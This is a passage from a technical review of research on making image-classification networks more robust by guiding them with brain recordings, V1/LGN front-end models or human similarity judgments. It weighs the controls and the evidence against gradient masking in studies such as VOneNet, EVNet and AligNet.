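The scans come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of people looking at thousands of everyday photographs. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of individual neurons. Each measurement here covers a block of tissue 1.8 millimeters wide. The main results rely on the participant with the cleanest signal, who saw 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times.

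This person had not seen the pictures that the networks would learn to classify, so the researchers trained predictors to supply the missing responses, as in the monkey V1 study. They trained a separate ResNet18 for each of the seven brain areas on 8,859 photographs and used the other 982 to check the predictions. All seven did far better than predictors trained on mismatched photographs and scans, whose predictions had almost no correlation with the real responses.

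Shao and colleagues then trained another ResNet18 to sort pictures into 50 ImageNet categories, which they chose to resemble the photographs in the scanner. This network had two outputs. One named the category, and the other, the "neural head", tried to reproduce the predicted brain response to the same picture:

L = L_task + α ‖h(z) − g(x)‖²

Here x is the picture, z is the network's late-layer representation of it, h(z) is the output of the neural head and g(x) is the predictor's output. L_task and α mean the same as in the mouse experiment. The predictor no longer changes at this stage. Before testing, the researchers removed the neural head, which left an ordinary classifier.

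They also trained four comparison networks. One had no brain target, and another had to match the output of a predictor with random, untrained weights. The last two used the trained predictors, one for V1 and one for TO, the area that turned out to help most, but had to match the response predicted for a different, randomly chosen picture.

### Later areas, larger gains

The main test was projected gradient descent at a range of perturbation sizes. The four comparison networks were about equally easy to fool, and all seven brain-guided networks did better:

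| Area that guided the network | What the area is known for | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Edges and other fine details | Above all comparison networks |
| V4 | An intermediate stage | Higher |
| LO (lateral occipital) | Whole shapes | Higher than V4 |
| VO (ventral occipital) and PHC (parahippocampal) | Objects and scenes | Higher than LO |
| TO (temporal-occipital) | Motion and three-dimensional shape | Highest |

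V2 gave no more protection than V1, so the gains did not grow at every step. But the overall order of the brain areas was the same under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, which makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation. Scans from three other participants produced a similar order, as did tests on CIFAR-100. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, perhaps because its tiny pictures are unlike the photographs shown to participants in the scanner.

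The researchers also tested whether the protection extended beyond classification. They froze each network's features and trained a second system to write captions from them. Attacks on the pictures damaged the captions least for the networks guided by later areas, and the networks ranked in the same order as they had for classification. At least part of the protection must therefore come from the features that the two tasks share.

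The brain-guided networks also had smoother loss surfaces, meaning that the loss changed more slowly as the pixels changed. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, is a simpler way to get smoothness. Shao and colleagues therefore trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, which covered a similar range of smoothness. These networks relied less on shape than the ones guided by later brain areas, and were easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the unguided network.

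This comparison shows that the brain target did more than smooth the network, but not that the extra effect was specific to the brain. The weight-decay networks had representations much like those of the unguided network, so it makes sense that they shared its weaknesses. Any target that pushed a network toward different features might have given it some protection against attacks designed against another network.

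### The size of the effect

The 2024 paper reports accuracy under attack as a share of each network's accuracy on clean pictures, so a network can score higher than another while labeling fewer attacked pictures correctly. For example, a network that gets 80 percent of clean pictures and 20 percent of attacked ones right scores 25 percent, while one that gets 60 and 18 percent right scores 30 percent. The slides for a talk by Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness*, give the largest gain as 22 percent but don't specify whether this is also relative to clean accuracy.

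The order of the areas, at least, doesn't seem to depend on how robustness is calculated. In their 2026 study of spatial frequency, Shao and colleagues measured robustness as the area under the curve of plain accuracy across attack sizes, and guidance from later areas still helped more. Five training runs per network gave very similar results.

There is good evidence that guidance from later visual areas improves robustness more than guidance from V1, but none that it helps enough to compete with adversarial training, the standard defense. Shao and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network. Their results also can't be compared fairly with published accuracies for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, because their networks chose among only 50, which is much easier.

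### Copying a network that imitates a brain

The brain-guided networks learned from the scans only indirectly, by learning to reproduce the output of another network that had been trained on them. This common technique, called distillation, can pass on useful features whether or not they came from a brain. In the monkey V1 study, Safarani and colleagues had already used it to pass on robustness from a purely artificial network. Perhaps the TO predictor helped only because it was a trained network with good features.

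The controls rule out some simpler explanations, but not this one:

| Target during training | Fits the picture? | From a trained network? | From brain data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained predictor | Yes | No | No |
| V1 or TO predictor, shuffled | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predictor for any of the seven areas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing control | Yes | Yes | No |

The untrained predictor's output still depends on the picture, so its failure shows that an arbitrary function of the picture is not enough to produce the gains. The shuffled targets show that the gains did not come from general regularization or from noise with the statistics of brain data. Neither control tests a target that describes the picture well but is unrelated to the brain.

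The seven areas partly control for one another. The V1 and TO predictors had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs, so distillation alone can't explain why TO worked better than V1. But the TO predictor may have learned more about which objects are in a photograph. The late layers of an ordinary classifier also contain that information.

TO's success is also surprising, because it overlaps with a region known mainly for responding to motion, and researchers seldom study it in connection with object recognition. Shao and colleagues point out that the TO scans were less noisy than those of other areas and that the TO predictor was more accurate. Cleaner targets had also given better results in the mouse experiment. Shao and colleagues leave open whether TO did best because of what it represents or because its data were better. One way to find out would be to add noise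 to the TO scans until the TO predictor was no more accurate than the one for V4, and then see whether TO still helped more.

These experiments lack a control that guides a network with a non-brain target of equal quality. Researchers could take a late layer of an ordinary classifier, reduce its activity to as many dimensions as the TO data, and add noise until a ResNet18 trained on the same 8,859 photographs predicted this activity as accurately as one predicts the TO data. They would then guide a new network with those predictions. If it became as robust as the TO-guided network, the brain data would have added nothing that an ordinary classifier lacks. Repeating this with early and middle layers would show whether the order of the gains is specific to the brain. The current results show that the target's content matters and that later areas supply better content than V1, but they don't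 show that this content has to come from a brain.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the networks copied the brain's own robustness. It studies networks that predict responses in the same fMRI dataset and finds brain-like "local coding axes", roughly the directions in which a small change to a picture most affects the response, in predictors built on adversarially trained networks but not in those built on standard ones. A standard predictor can therefore be fairly accurate on photographs but still react to small changes differently from the brain. Shao and colleagues' predictors had no adversarial training, so they may have the same flaw. If they do, the guided networks must have gained their robustness from something else, such as the way the brain groups whole photographs.

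### Grouping by category

Shao and colleagues tested this idea in the 2025 revision of their paper, now called *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*. In later brain areas, the responses to all pictures in a category took up a smaller region and were easier to separate from the responses to other categories with a flat boundary. The guided networks acquired the same properties, and the networks that had more of them were more robust.

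The researchers then guided networks with these category regions alone. In an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session, Shao, Zhou and Beck explain that this method matches the network to the brain at the level of whole categories, without requiring it to reproduce the brain's response to each picture. The method still made the networks more robust, and later areas again helped more.

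If category regions are enough, researchers may not need a brain scanner and could try to compute similar regions from category labels or from another network. But ordinary classifiers also learn to separate categories, and they remain easy to fool. If the theory is right, the brain's arrangement must have some geometric property that ordinary training doesn't produce. Shao and colleagues have not yet identified that property.

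People recognize objects mainly from a band of medium detail, between 28 and 56 cycles per image. In their 2026 study, Shao and colleagues found that the more a brain-guided or comparison network relied on this band, the more robust it was, with a correlation of 0.98. But when they used their scrambling method to make new networks rely on the band, those networks became less robust. Training networks to rely on this band together with very coarse detail also reduced robustness. The correlation is therefore not good evidence that relying on the band makes networks robust.

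The shift toward coarse detail that Li and colleagues had proposed for V1 did better. Most of the networks that Shao and colleagues shifted toward coarse detail gained little robustness, but one became as robust as the LO-guided network without any brain data, though not as robust as the TO-guided network. It was trained on pictures in which only the coarser detail was intact, with a cutoff that varied from picture to picture. Its robustness probably came from a different mechanism than that of the LO-guided network.

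### Training on the recordings themselves

One way to avoid the distillation objection is to leave out the predictor. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) trained a small network to classify CIFAR-100 images while matching macaque recordings from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. They tested the network on 19 common corruptions, but not on adversarial attacks.

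They compared three formulas for matching the network to the recordings. DCCA finds combinations of network features and neural responses that correlate as strongly as possible. InfoNCE trains the network so that its features for each picture match the neural response to that picture better than the responses to other pictures. VICReg brings matching pairs together while keeping the features varied and preventing them from duplicating one another.

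When DCCA used one area at a time, only IT helped, and only on pixelation and JPEG compression. With all three areas at once, DCCA gave no statistically significant gain. InfoNCE improved accuracy on low-contrast pictures (the abstract reports gains on two corruptions, the results section on one). VICReg improved accuracy on four corruptions (contrast, saturation, fog and frost). V1 data had not helped with weather in the earlier monkey study, so the later areas may contribute something different. The support for this is weak, though, because VICReg helped on only four of the 19 corruptions and the other two formulas helped on fewer.

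A control with shuffled recordings is useful only alongside a network with no brain target. Shuffling sharply reduced the DCCA network's accuracy on every corruption, but with correctly matched recordings this network was no better than one without brain data, so the drop mainly shows that mismatched recordings did harm. With VICReg, shuffling made a significant difference on 9 of the 19 corruptions, and with InfoNCE on none. Shao and colleagues had both controls, and their shuffled networks were about as robust as the unguided one, so harm from mismatched recordings can't explain their gains.

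Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) had reported better results with macaque IT. According to Jain and colleagues, matching a deeper network to IT recordings made it more robust to attacks, brought its behavior closer to people's, and improved its match to IT in new animals and on new images. Jain and colleagues suggest that the recordings may have had a stronger regularizing effect because the monkeys saw only simple pictures of single objects from ten categories.

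Jain and colleagues think that larger sets of recordings would help and propose using a predictor to generate more responses. The distillation objection would then apply again, and their experiment would need the same non-brain control as the human experiment.

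## Placing a model of primary visual cortex in front of a network

Engineers can also build brain-like features into a network instead of training it to match recordings. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, built networks called VOneNets by replacing the first layers of ordinary image classifiers with a fixed model of primate V1. In the main test, a VOneNet labeled about half of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with about a sixth for the same classifier without the V1 model. But most of that gain depends on random noise inside the V1 model, and noise makes robustness hard to measure.

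The idea came from a comparison of 30 existing ImageNet networks. The researchers measured how well each network predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 pictures of textures and noise. They also measured its accuracy under very weak attacks, such as one that changed each color value by at most 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 255. The two measures correlated at 0.85. Three networks with adversarial training predicted V1 better than all the others, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

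Robustness may produce V1 likeness. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* that adversarially trained networks predicted macaque V1 better than ordinary networks of the same design. Experiments with VOneNets test the reverse, whether V1 likeness produces robustness.

### How the V1 model works

The V1 model begins with a bank of Gabor filters, a standard description of what V1 neurons respond to. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades toward its edges. For vertical stripes, its value at position (x, y) is

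g(x, y) = exp(−x²/2σ_x² − y²/2σ_y²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here f is the spatial frequency of the stripes, φ shifts them sideways, and σ_x and σ_y set the size and shape of the patch. Rotating the patch gives the other orientations. A filter responds strongly wherever the picture contains a matching edge or stripe. Dapello and colleagues drew each filter's orientation, frequency, size and shape at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in primates, whereas an ordinary network learns its first filters during training.

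The filters feed two kinds of units, modeled on simple and complex cells in V1. The 256 simple-cell channels keep positive filter responses and set negative ones to zero. Each of the 256 complex-cell channels combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so its response to a stripe barely depends on the stripe's exact position.

The last step adds noise. When an animal sees the same picture repeatedly, a V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time, and the variance of that number is about equal to its mean. To imitate this, the model scales each unit's activity to the number of spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, then adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the scaled activity. The average response to a picture is only 0.324 spikes, so the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. The noise stays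 on during training and afterward.

A small trained layer then compresses the 512 channels into the format that the rest of the classifier takes as input. The researchers kept the V1 model fixed and trained everything after it on ImageNet in the usual way. The V1 model predicted the recordings from macaque V1 better than any of the 27 networks without adversarial training.

### Gains against attacks and corruptions

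The main comparison used ResNet50, a 50-layer relative of the ResNet18 in the mouse experiment. The attack column shows average accuracy under six weak versions of projected gradient descent. The strongest ℓ∞ attack changed each color value by one step out of 255.

| Network | Attacked pictures | Corrupted pictures | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
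| ResNet50 with the V1 model | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50 trained on noisy and restyled pictures | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |

The paper's headline figure is an accuracy gain of 18 percentage points, averaged over attacks and corruptions. The gain was 34.7 points on attacks but only 1.2 on corruptions, so the claim that VOneNet is robust depends on whether the attacks were strong enough.

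VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training in this test and did better on clean pictures, without needing attacks to be generated during training. But the two were close only for very small perturbations. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) trained a slightly modified VOneNet and tested it on a wider range of perturbation sizes. The network labeled 30.4 percent of pictures correctly at 1/255, but only 1.2 percent at 4/255, the limit used for the adversarially trained network. Marques also co-led the original paper, so this is not an independent replication.

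### What the noise contributes

Dapello and colleagues next removed or changed one part of the V1 model at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the full VOneNet:

| Change to the V1 model | Attacked | Corrupted | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
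| No filters for fine detail | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters for coarse detail | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter settings spread evenly, not as in V1 | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Without noise, VOneNet kept only about 4 of the 34.7 points it had gained against attacks. But the noise helped much less without the V1 filters. Adding the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement against attacks and corruptions.

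It is less clear that the filters had to resemble V1 closely. For the last row of the table, the researchers sampled filter settings evenly from the range found in biology, ignoring how common each setting is in V1. This did not reduce robustness to attacks, but it lowered the score on corruptions by 1.1 points, nearly all of VOneNet's small gain. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) tests such networks on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures and argues that the match to V1 is essential. The 2020 results fit this claim for corruptions but not for attacks.

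V1 predictivity also cannot explain the effect of the noise. VOneNets with and without noise predicted V1 almost equally well, but their accuracy under attack differed by 30 points. Dapello and colleagues note this and conclude that the relationship between predicting V1 and resisting attacks is "far from resolved".

### The missing AutoAttack result

Noise can protect a network in two ways. It can force the later layers to learn features that small changes don't disturb, or it can merely make an attack harder to find, because the gradients differ each time the attacker computes them. In the second case, an attacker who repeated the computation enough times would still succeed.

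To guard against this, Dapello and colleagues made sure that gradients could pass through the noisy step, and averaged 10 gradient estimates before each change to the picture. They also confirmed that attacks grew stronger with more steps, and that accuracy fell to zero as the permitted perturbation grew. When Piper and colleagues later raised the number of averaged estimates from 10 to 64, VOneNet's accuracy fell only slightly.

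The most informative check was to train a VOneNet with noise and then switch the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its advantage over the ordinary ResNet50. Since no randomness remained to interfere with the attack, training with noise had probably made the later layers more robust. But the check relied on projected gradient descent, and gradients can be misleading for reasons other than noise.

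Hoak and colleagues raised the main challenge in their survey of Brain-Score models. They had to drop all seven VOne models because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these models' robustness.

Hoak and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for any VOne model, so the exclusion of these models isn't evidence for or against their robustness. The survey therefore can't confirm the 2020 result. A good next step would be to run AutoAttack on a VOneNet with its noise switched off, because that network always gives the same output for the same image. The noisy version would need attacks designed for it.

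### Two biologically inspired defenses under stronger attacks

Hoak and colleagues have reason to be suspicious, because other defenses inspired by biology looked strong at first and then failed. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) started from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. An artificial unit adds up all its inputs, so an attacker can combine many tiny changes into a large one. Dendrites limit this because parts of them act like switches, either clearly on or clearly off.

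Nayebi and Ganguli imitated this by adding a training penalty that pushed units into saturation, the flat part of their response curve, where a small change in input barely changes the output. They tested the networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Under a simple one-step gradient attack, their convolutional network labeled 98.45 percent of digits correctly, compared with 5.62 percent for an ordinary network and 83.83 percent for an adversarially trained one. The saturated networks also kept different digits further apart in their representations, and their weights were distributed similarly to connection strengths in the brain. Both properties seemed to help explain the robustness.

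But saturation can also mask gradients through rounding, as extreme output scores did in the CIFAR-10 defense that Croce and Hein described. If a unit uses a sigmoid (a common S-shaped response curve) and is saturated, rounding can make its computed slope exactly zero even though the true slope is not.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated networks and found that for 97.9 percent of images, every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack left the picture unchanged. With a numerically stable estimate of the gradient, accuracy under attack fell from 96.6 to 1.7 percent for a sigmoid network, and from 98.0 to 8.4 percent for a network with another common response curve. They did not have the original code and could not be certain that the original networks would fail too. Still,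 their result removed the main reason to believe the defense worked. Brendel later advised Dapello and colleagues on adversarial attacks.

The second defense did well under AutoAttack, which makes it a more troubling case for VOneNet. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) was inspired by eye movements. Our eyes constantly make tiny jumps, and larger movements bring an object into parts of the visual field with lower resolution, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of a scene. Its network receives four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and color. The defense also combines predictions from several layers, using a rule that limits the influence of any one overconfident layer.

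They reported robust accuracies of about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 at the usual limit of 8/255, without adversarial training. These figures were close to or above the best at the time. They also took it as a sign of robustness that the changes they made to pictures to alter the network's answer often looked meaningful to people.

Later that year, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models using the defense's public code. Under AutoAttack, the models scored 62 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100. Under attacks adapted to the defense, the scores fell to 11 and 14 percent. The defense's randomness and its rule for combining layers had masked the gradients. The tests used 100 pictures from each dataset, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

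Zhang and colleagues also showed that the original attack was too weak. They modified the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one only 60 percent of the time. Fort found that a bug in the first version of their own evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version.

Robust networks often have gradients that make sense to people, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network can have such gradients without being robust. They call arguments based on human vision "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". Their results also mean that a good AutoAttack score would not establish that the noisy VOneNet is robust. VOneNet's creators did more to account for randomness than either of these defenses' creators did. That is a reason to take their result more seriously,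 but VOneNet still needs to be tested with stronger attacks.

### Adding a retina and thalamus

Signals pass through the retina and a relay in the thalamus called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) before they reach V1. Piper and colleagues added a model of these two stages in front of the V1 model and called the result EVNet. The new block first adjusts for brightness by subtracting the picture's average pixel value from each pixel and dividing the result by that average. If the average is 0.5, pixels of 0.4 and 0.6 become −0.2 and 0.2, and halving the light would not change these results. Each filter then compares a small spot with its surroundings, and a further step reduces responses where local contrast is high. Two pathways do this in parallel, one sensitive to color and one not. The block also adds its own noise.

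Piper and colleagues tuned the block to match published measurements of LGN neurons, then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. They compared it with adversarial training and with PRIME, a method that trains networks on pictures altered in many random ways:

| Network | Attacked | Corrupted | Distribution shifts | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 75.4% |
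| VOneNet | 26.1% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 72.9% |
| EVNet | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 70.4% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 31.3% | 32.5% | 39.5% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50 with PRIME | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 76.0% |
| EVNet with PRIME | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

The attack scores are lower than in the 2020 table because they include perturbations of up to 16/255. Adding the retina and thalamus raised each category of robustness by one to two points and lowered the score on clean pictures by 2.5 points. PRIME alone improved robustness to corruptions far more than the biological front end did. Combining the two mainly improved resistance to attacks.

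All of these attacks used projected gradient descent, with the same averaging over noise as in 2020 and similar checks for gradient masking, so EVNet's robustness is as open to doubt as VOneNet's. An earlier version, in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), avoided part of the problem by leaving the noise out of the V1 model, but used the smaller Tiny ImageNet images. Bansal and Kancharla, in *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use a model of the LGN to guide the network's gradients during training. They also add a term that rewards stability under noise, so showing that the LGN model itself helps would require a control with that term alone.

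Piper and colleagues also removed parts of EVNet, and found that V1 likeness and robustness did not consistently change together. They measured likeness by comparing 22 properties of the network's units, such as preferred orientation and response to surrounding stripes, with those of V1 neurons. Removing the contrast step lowered this score from 0.826 to 0.768, but average robustness on a reduced set of attacks plus the other tests only fell from 44.6 to 44.4 percent. Removing the colorless pathway lowered likeness to 0.763 and left robustness at 44.8 percent. Removing the color pathway raised likeness to 0.845 and lowered robustness to 38.4 percent, but clean accuracy also fell by almost 10 points, so this network was worse at recognizing objects in general.

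Even removing the V1 model made little difference. With only models of the retina and thalamus in front of the network, average robustness was 44.3 percent. Accuracy under attack was 2 points lower than with the full front end, but accuracy on both corrupted and clean pictures was slightly higher.

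## Training on human similarity judgments and attention maps

Human judgments are much cheaper to collect than brain recordings, and they can capture what pictures mean as well as how they look. Researchers have trained networks on people's judgments of which pictures are alike, on maps of the image regions people rely on, and on the mixture of labels people give to ambiguous pictures. In the largest of these experiments, AligNet, training on the judgments made vision models much more human-like, and the models also generalized better. But much of the improvement in learning from single examples also appeared without the human judgments.

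### Which picture does not belong

AligNet uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because the models rely more on background color and texture. The public THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

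To get a choice from a network, researchers take its representation x of each picture and compute the dot product S of each pair. The pair with the highest similarity belongs together, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. A standard formula turns the three similarities into probabilities:

p(i and j belong together) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

If the similarity is 2 between a tapir and a sheep, and 0 between each of them and a birthday cake, the network picks the cake with a probability of 7.39 / 9.39, or about 79 percent.

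Some of the AligNet researchers had already tried a simpler method. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) kept the network's weights fixed and learned a linear transformation of its representations that brought its choices closer to people's. A straightforward version made the representations less useful for other tasks. THINGS has only one picture of each kind of object, so it doesn't show how to tell two dogs apart, and the transformation could discard such details. The researchers therefore added a term that preserved each picture's nearest neighbors. The result was slightly less human-like, but it improved learning from few examples and the detection of unusual images.

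### How AligNet works

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced AligNet, which also changes the network's weights. When a whole network was trained directly on THINGS, it overfitted to the small set of pictures, and its accuracy on ImageNet categories learned from one example each almost always fell below its original level. The researchers needed judgments about far more pictures than people could judge, so they built a model to imitate human judgments.

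This "teacher" is SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained to match images with text. The researchers kept its weights fixed and learned a transformation of its representations, x′ = Wx + b. They chose W and b to minimize

(mismatch with human choice probabilities) + λ ‖W − cI‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged, and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. The second term keeps W close to a rescaling, so nearby pictures stay nearby. The human probabilities come from a statistical model of the THINGS responses, which estimates how people would split on each triplet. If two thirds of people would pick the starfish, the teacher learns that proportion, not just the most common answer. The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with individual human choices from 44.2 to 61.7 percent. Random guessing would score 33.3 percent, and disagreement among people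 limits any model to about 66.7 percent.

The researchers then ran the teacher on ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures and grouped the pictures into 500 clusters by how similarly the teacher represented them. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet.

Finally, they trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities. For each triplet, the loss is

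L = Σ p log(p / q) + λ ‖θ − θ*‖²

The sum runs over the three possible pairs, where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. The sum is zero if p and q are equal for every pair. The second term penalizes moving the student's weights θ far from their starting values θ*, to preserve the effects of its earlier training.

To test the students on new pictures and new people, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected judgments from 473 participants, a dataset they call Levels. The three pictures in a triplet come from one, two or three categories. The networks had the most trouble with triplets from three categories, where the answer often depends on an abstract property such as being alive. The table shows how often each network made the same choice as most participants on these triplets. The middle column of results comes from a control in which the teacher never received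 the human judgments.

| Student | Original training | Before | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| DINOv1 | Images without labels | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | More images without labels | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | Matching images and text | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

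With the full method, all five networks exceeded 61.9 percent, the rate at which one participant agreed with the majority of the other four who saw the same triplet. A network can exceed this rate because it can learn to give the typical answer, while an individual's answer includes personal quirks.

After retraining, the representations followed the hierarchy of human concepts. The original ViT-B had placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their colors or textures, but the retrained one placed them near other animals.

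### Better generalization, with exceptions

Muttenthaler and colleagues next tested whether the new representations were more useful by freezing each network and training only a linear classifier on its representations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had used the same method in their survey, which found a link between human-likeness and learning from few examples.

With one labeled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset and fell slightly in the other eight. The datasets included pictures of birds, satellite photographs and images of tissue samples. The largest relative gain was for DINOv2 on a dataset of pet breeds, where accuracy rose 2.7-fold. With ten pictures per category, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for a small ImageNet classifier, 6.3 for the medium-sized ViT-B and 8.3 for a large one.

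Every network also improved on all four BREEDS tests, in which the training and test pictures show different kinds of the same thing. For example, a classifier might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. ViT-B's accuracy on one of the tests more than doubled. But BREEDS is built from ImageNet categories, and AligNet's triplets also came from ImageNet, so the students had already seen poodles during AligNet training, often paired with similar animals. Only the final classifier hadn't been trained on the breed, so these gains are weaker evidence of how the networks would handle objects that are new to the whole network.

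On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points. CapPa gained the most, at 9.5 points. Accuracy stayed low for some networks, with ViT-B reaching 15.2 percent and SigLIP 37 percent.

Gains on visibly altered or unusual images were smaller. Average accuracy rose 1.8 points on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C and 1.4 points on the paintings, toys and statues of ImageNet-R. The SigLIP models, however, got slightly worse on both. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, gained almost nothing or lost accuracy on this group of tests, though it usually still improved on BREEDS and at learning from few examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that AligNet gives networks clearer concepts but does not help when corruption or artistic style causes the mistake.

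The *Nature* paper describes the robustness gains as comparable to those of methods designed to improve robustness, including adversarial training. The figures for those methods come from another research team's survey, so differences in training and testing may affect the comparison. The tests were also poorly suited to judging adversarial training, which is meant to protect against deliberate attacks. In the survey, an adversarially trained ViT-B scored 8.8 percent on ImageNet-A, while an ordinary one scored 11.3 percent.

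None of AligNet's tests used deliberate attacks, and there is little reason to expect the method to protect much against them. It changes how a network groups whole objects, mostly in its later layers. When the researchers tested the early layers on human judgments of small distortions in image patches, the kind an attacker uses, agreement with people changed by less than two percentage points.

### What the human judgments added

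Besides human judgments, AligNet gives the student model a larger and better network to learn from, carefully chosen triplets, and graded probabilities instead of single right answers. Any of these three additions could improve generalization.

In the most important control, shown in the middle column of the table, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, without the transformation fitted to THINGS. Most of the improvement in one-shot learning remained. Adding the human data improved accuracy further in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. This additional gain was statistically significant but much smaller than the gain from distillation alone.

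The human data made the networks much more human-like but only slightly better at learning from one example. ViT-B matched people on 56.2 percent of the broad triplets after learning from the ordinary teacher and on 67.7 percent after learning from the human-trained one. For DINOv2, the difference was 19 points. If likeness were the main reason for the gain in one-shot learning, that gain should have been larger.

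The human data meaningfully changed the representations. The researchers found 200 pairs of pictures from the same category whose similarity differed most between the two versions of ViT-B, and asked 49 people to rate how similar their content was. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the version trained with human data had placed close together. The version trained without human data seemed to group pictures by superficial features such as color and style.

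The choice of triplets also mattered. Random triplets gave clearly worse one-shot accuracy than triplets drawn from the teacher's clusters, but triplets chosen using ImageNet's category labels gave practically the same results as those from the clusters.

Muttenthaler and colleagues did not report the control without human data for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, where the case for AligNet looks strongest. They offer indirect evidence for BREEDS. The teacher network itself improved after AligNet training, and on one test some students overtook it, which suggests that they learned something the original teacher did not know. A network that started from random weights and trained only on AligNet also did as well as the other students on two of the four tests. (It was much worse at one-shot ImageNet classification, with about 27 percent accuracy compared with 56 percent for SigLIP.)

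This evidence is consistent with a benefit from human judgments, but the format of the triplets could also explain it. A network does better on BREEDS if it groups related categories, and training on the triplets encourages this grouping because each contains two related pictures and an unrelated one. Retraining the teacher on its own unmodified judgments of the same triplets might also have improved it. Testing this would take little extra work, since the researchers had already built everything needed.

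Graded probabilities are harder to rule out as an explanation. The ordinary teacher also supplies them, so they cannot explain the whole difference between the two teachers. But the transformation can change the scale of the similarities, and therefore how evenly the teacher spreads its probabilities. A fairer comparison would adjust the ordinary teacher until its probabilities were as evenly spread as the transformed teacher's. Another control would fit the transformation to distances in WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy behind ImageNet's categories. If that worked equally well, the students would have benefited from a good hierarchy of concepts, which engineers could get without collecting human similarity judgments.

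### Different judgments help with different tasks

What a network learns from human similarity judgments depends on the kind of similarity people judge. Sundaram and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, trained networks on judgments about computer-generated images that differed in features such as layout, pose and color. The networks became better at counting objects, estimating depth, dividing an image into its parts and retrieving similar images, but worse on some standard classification datasets.

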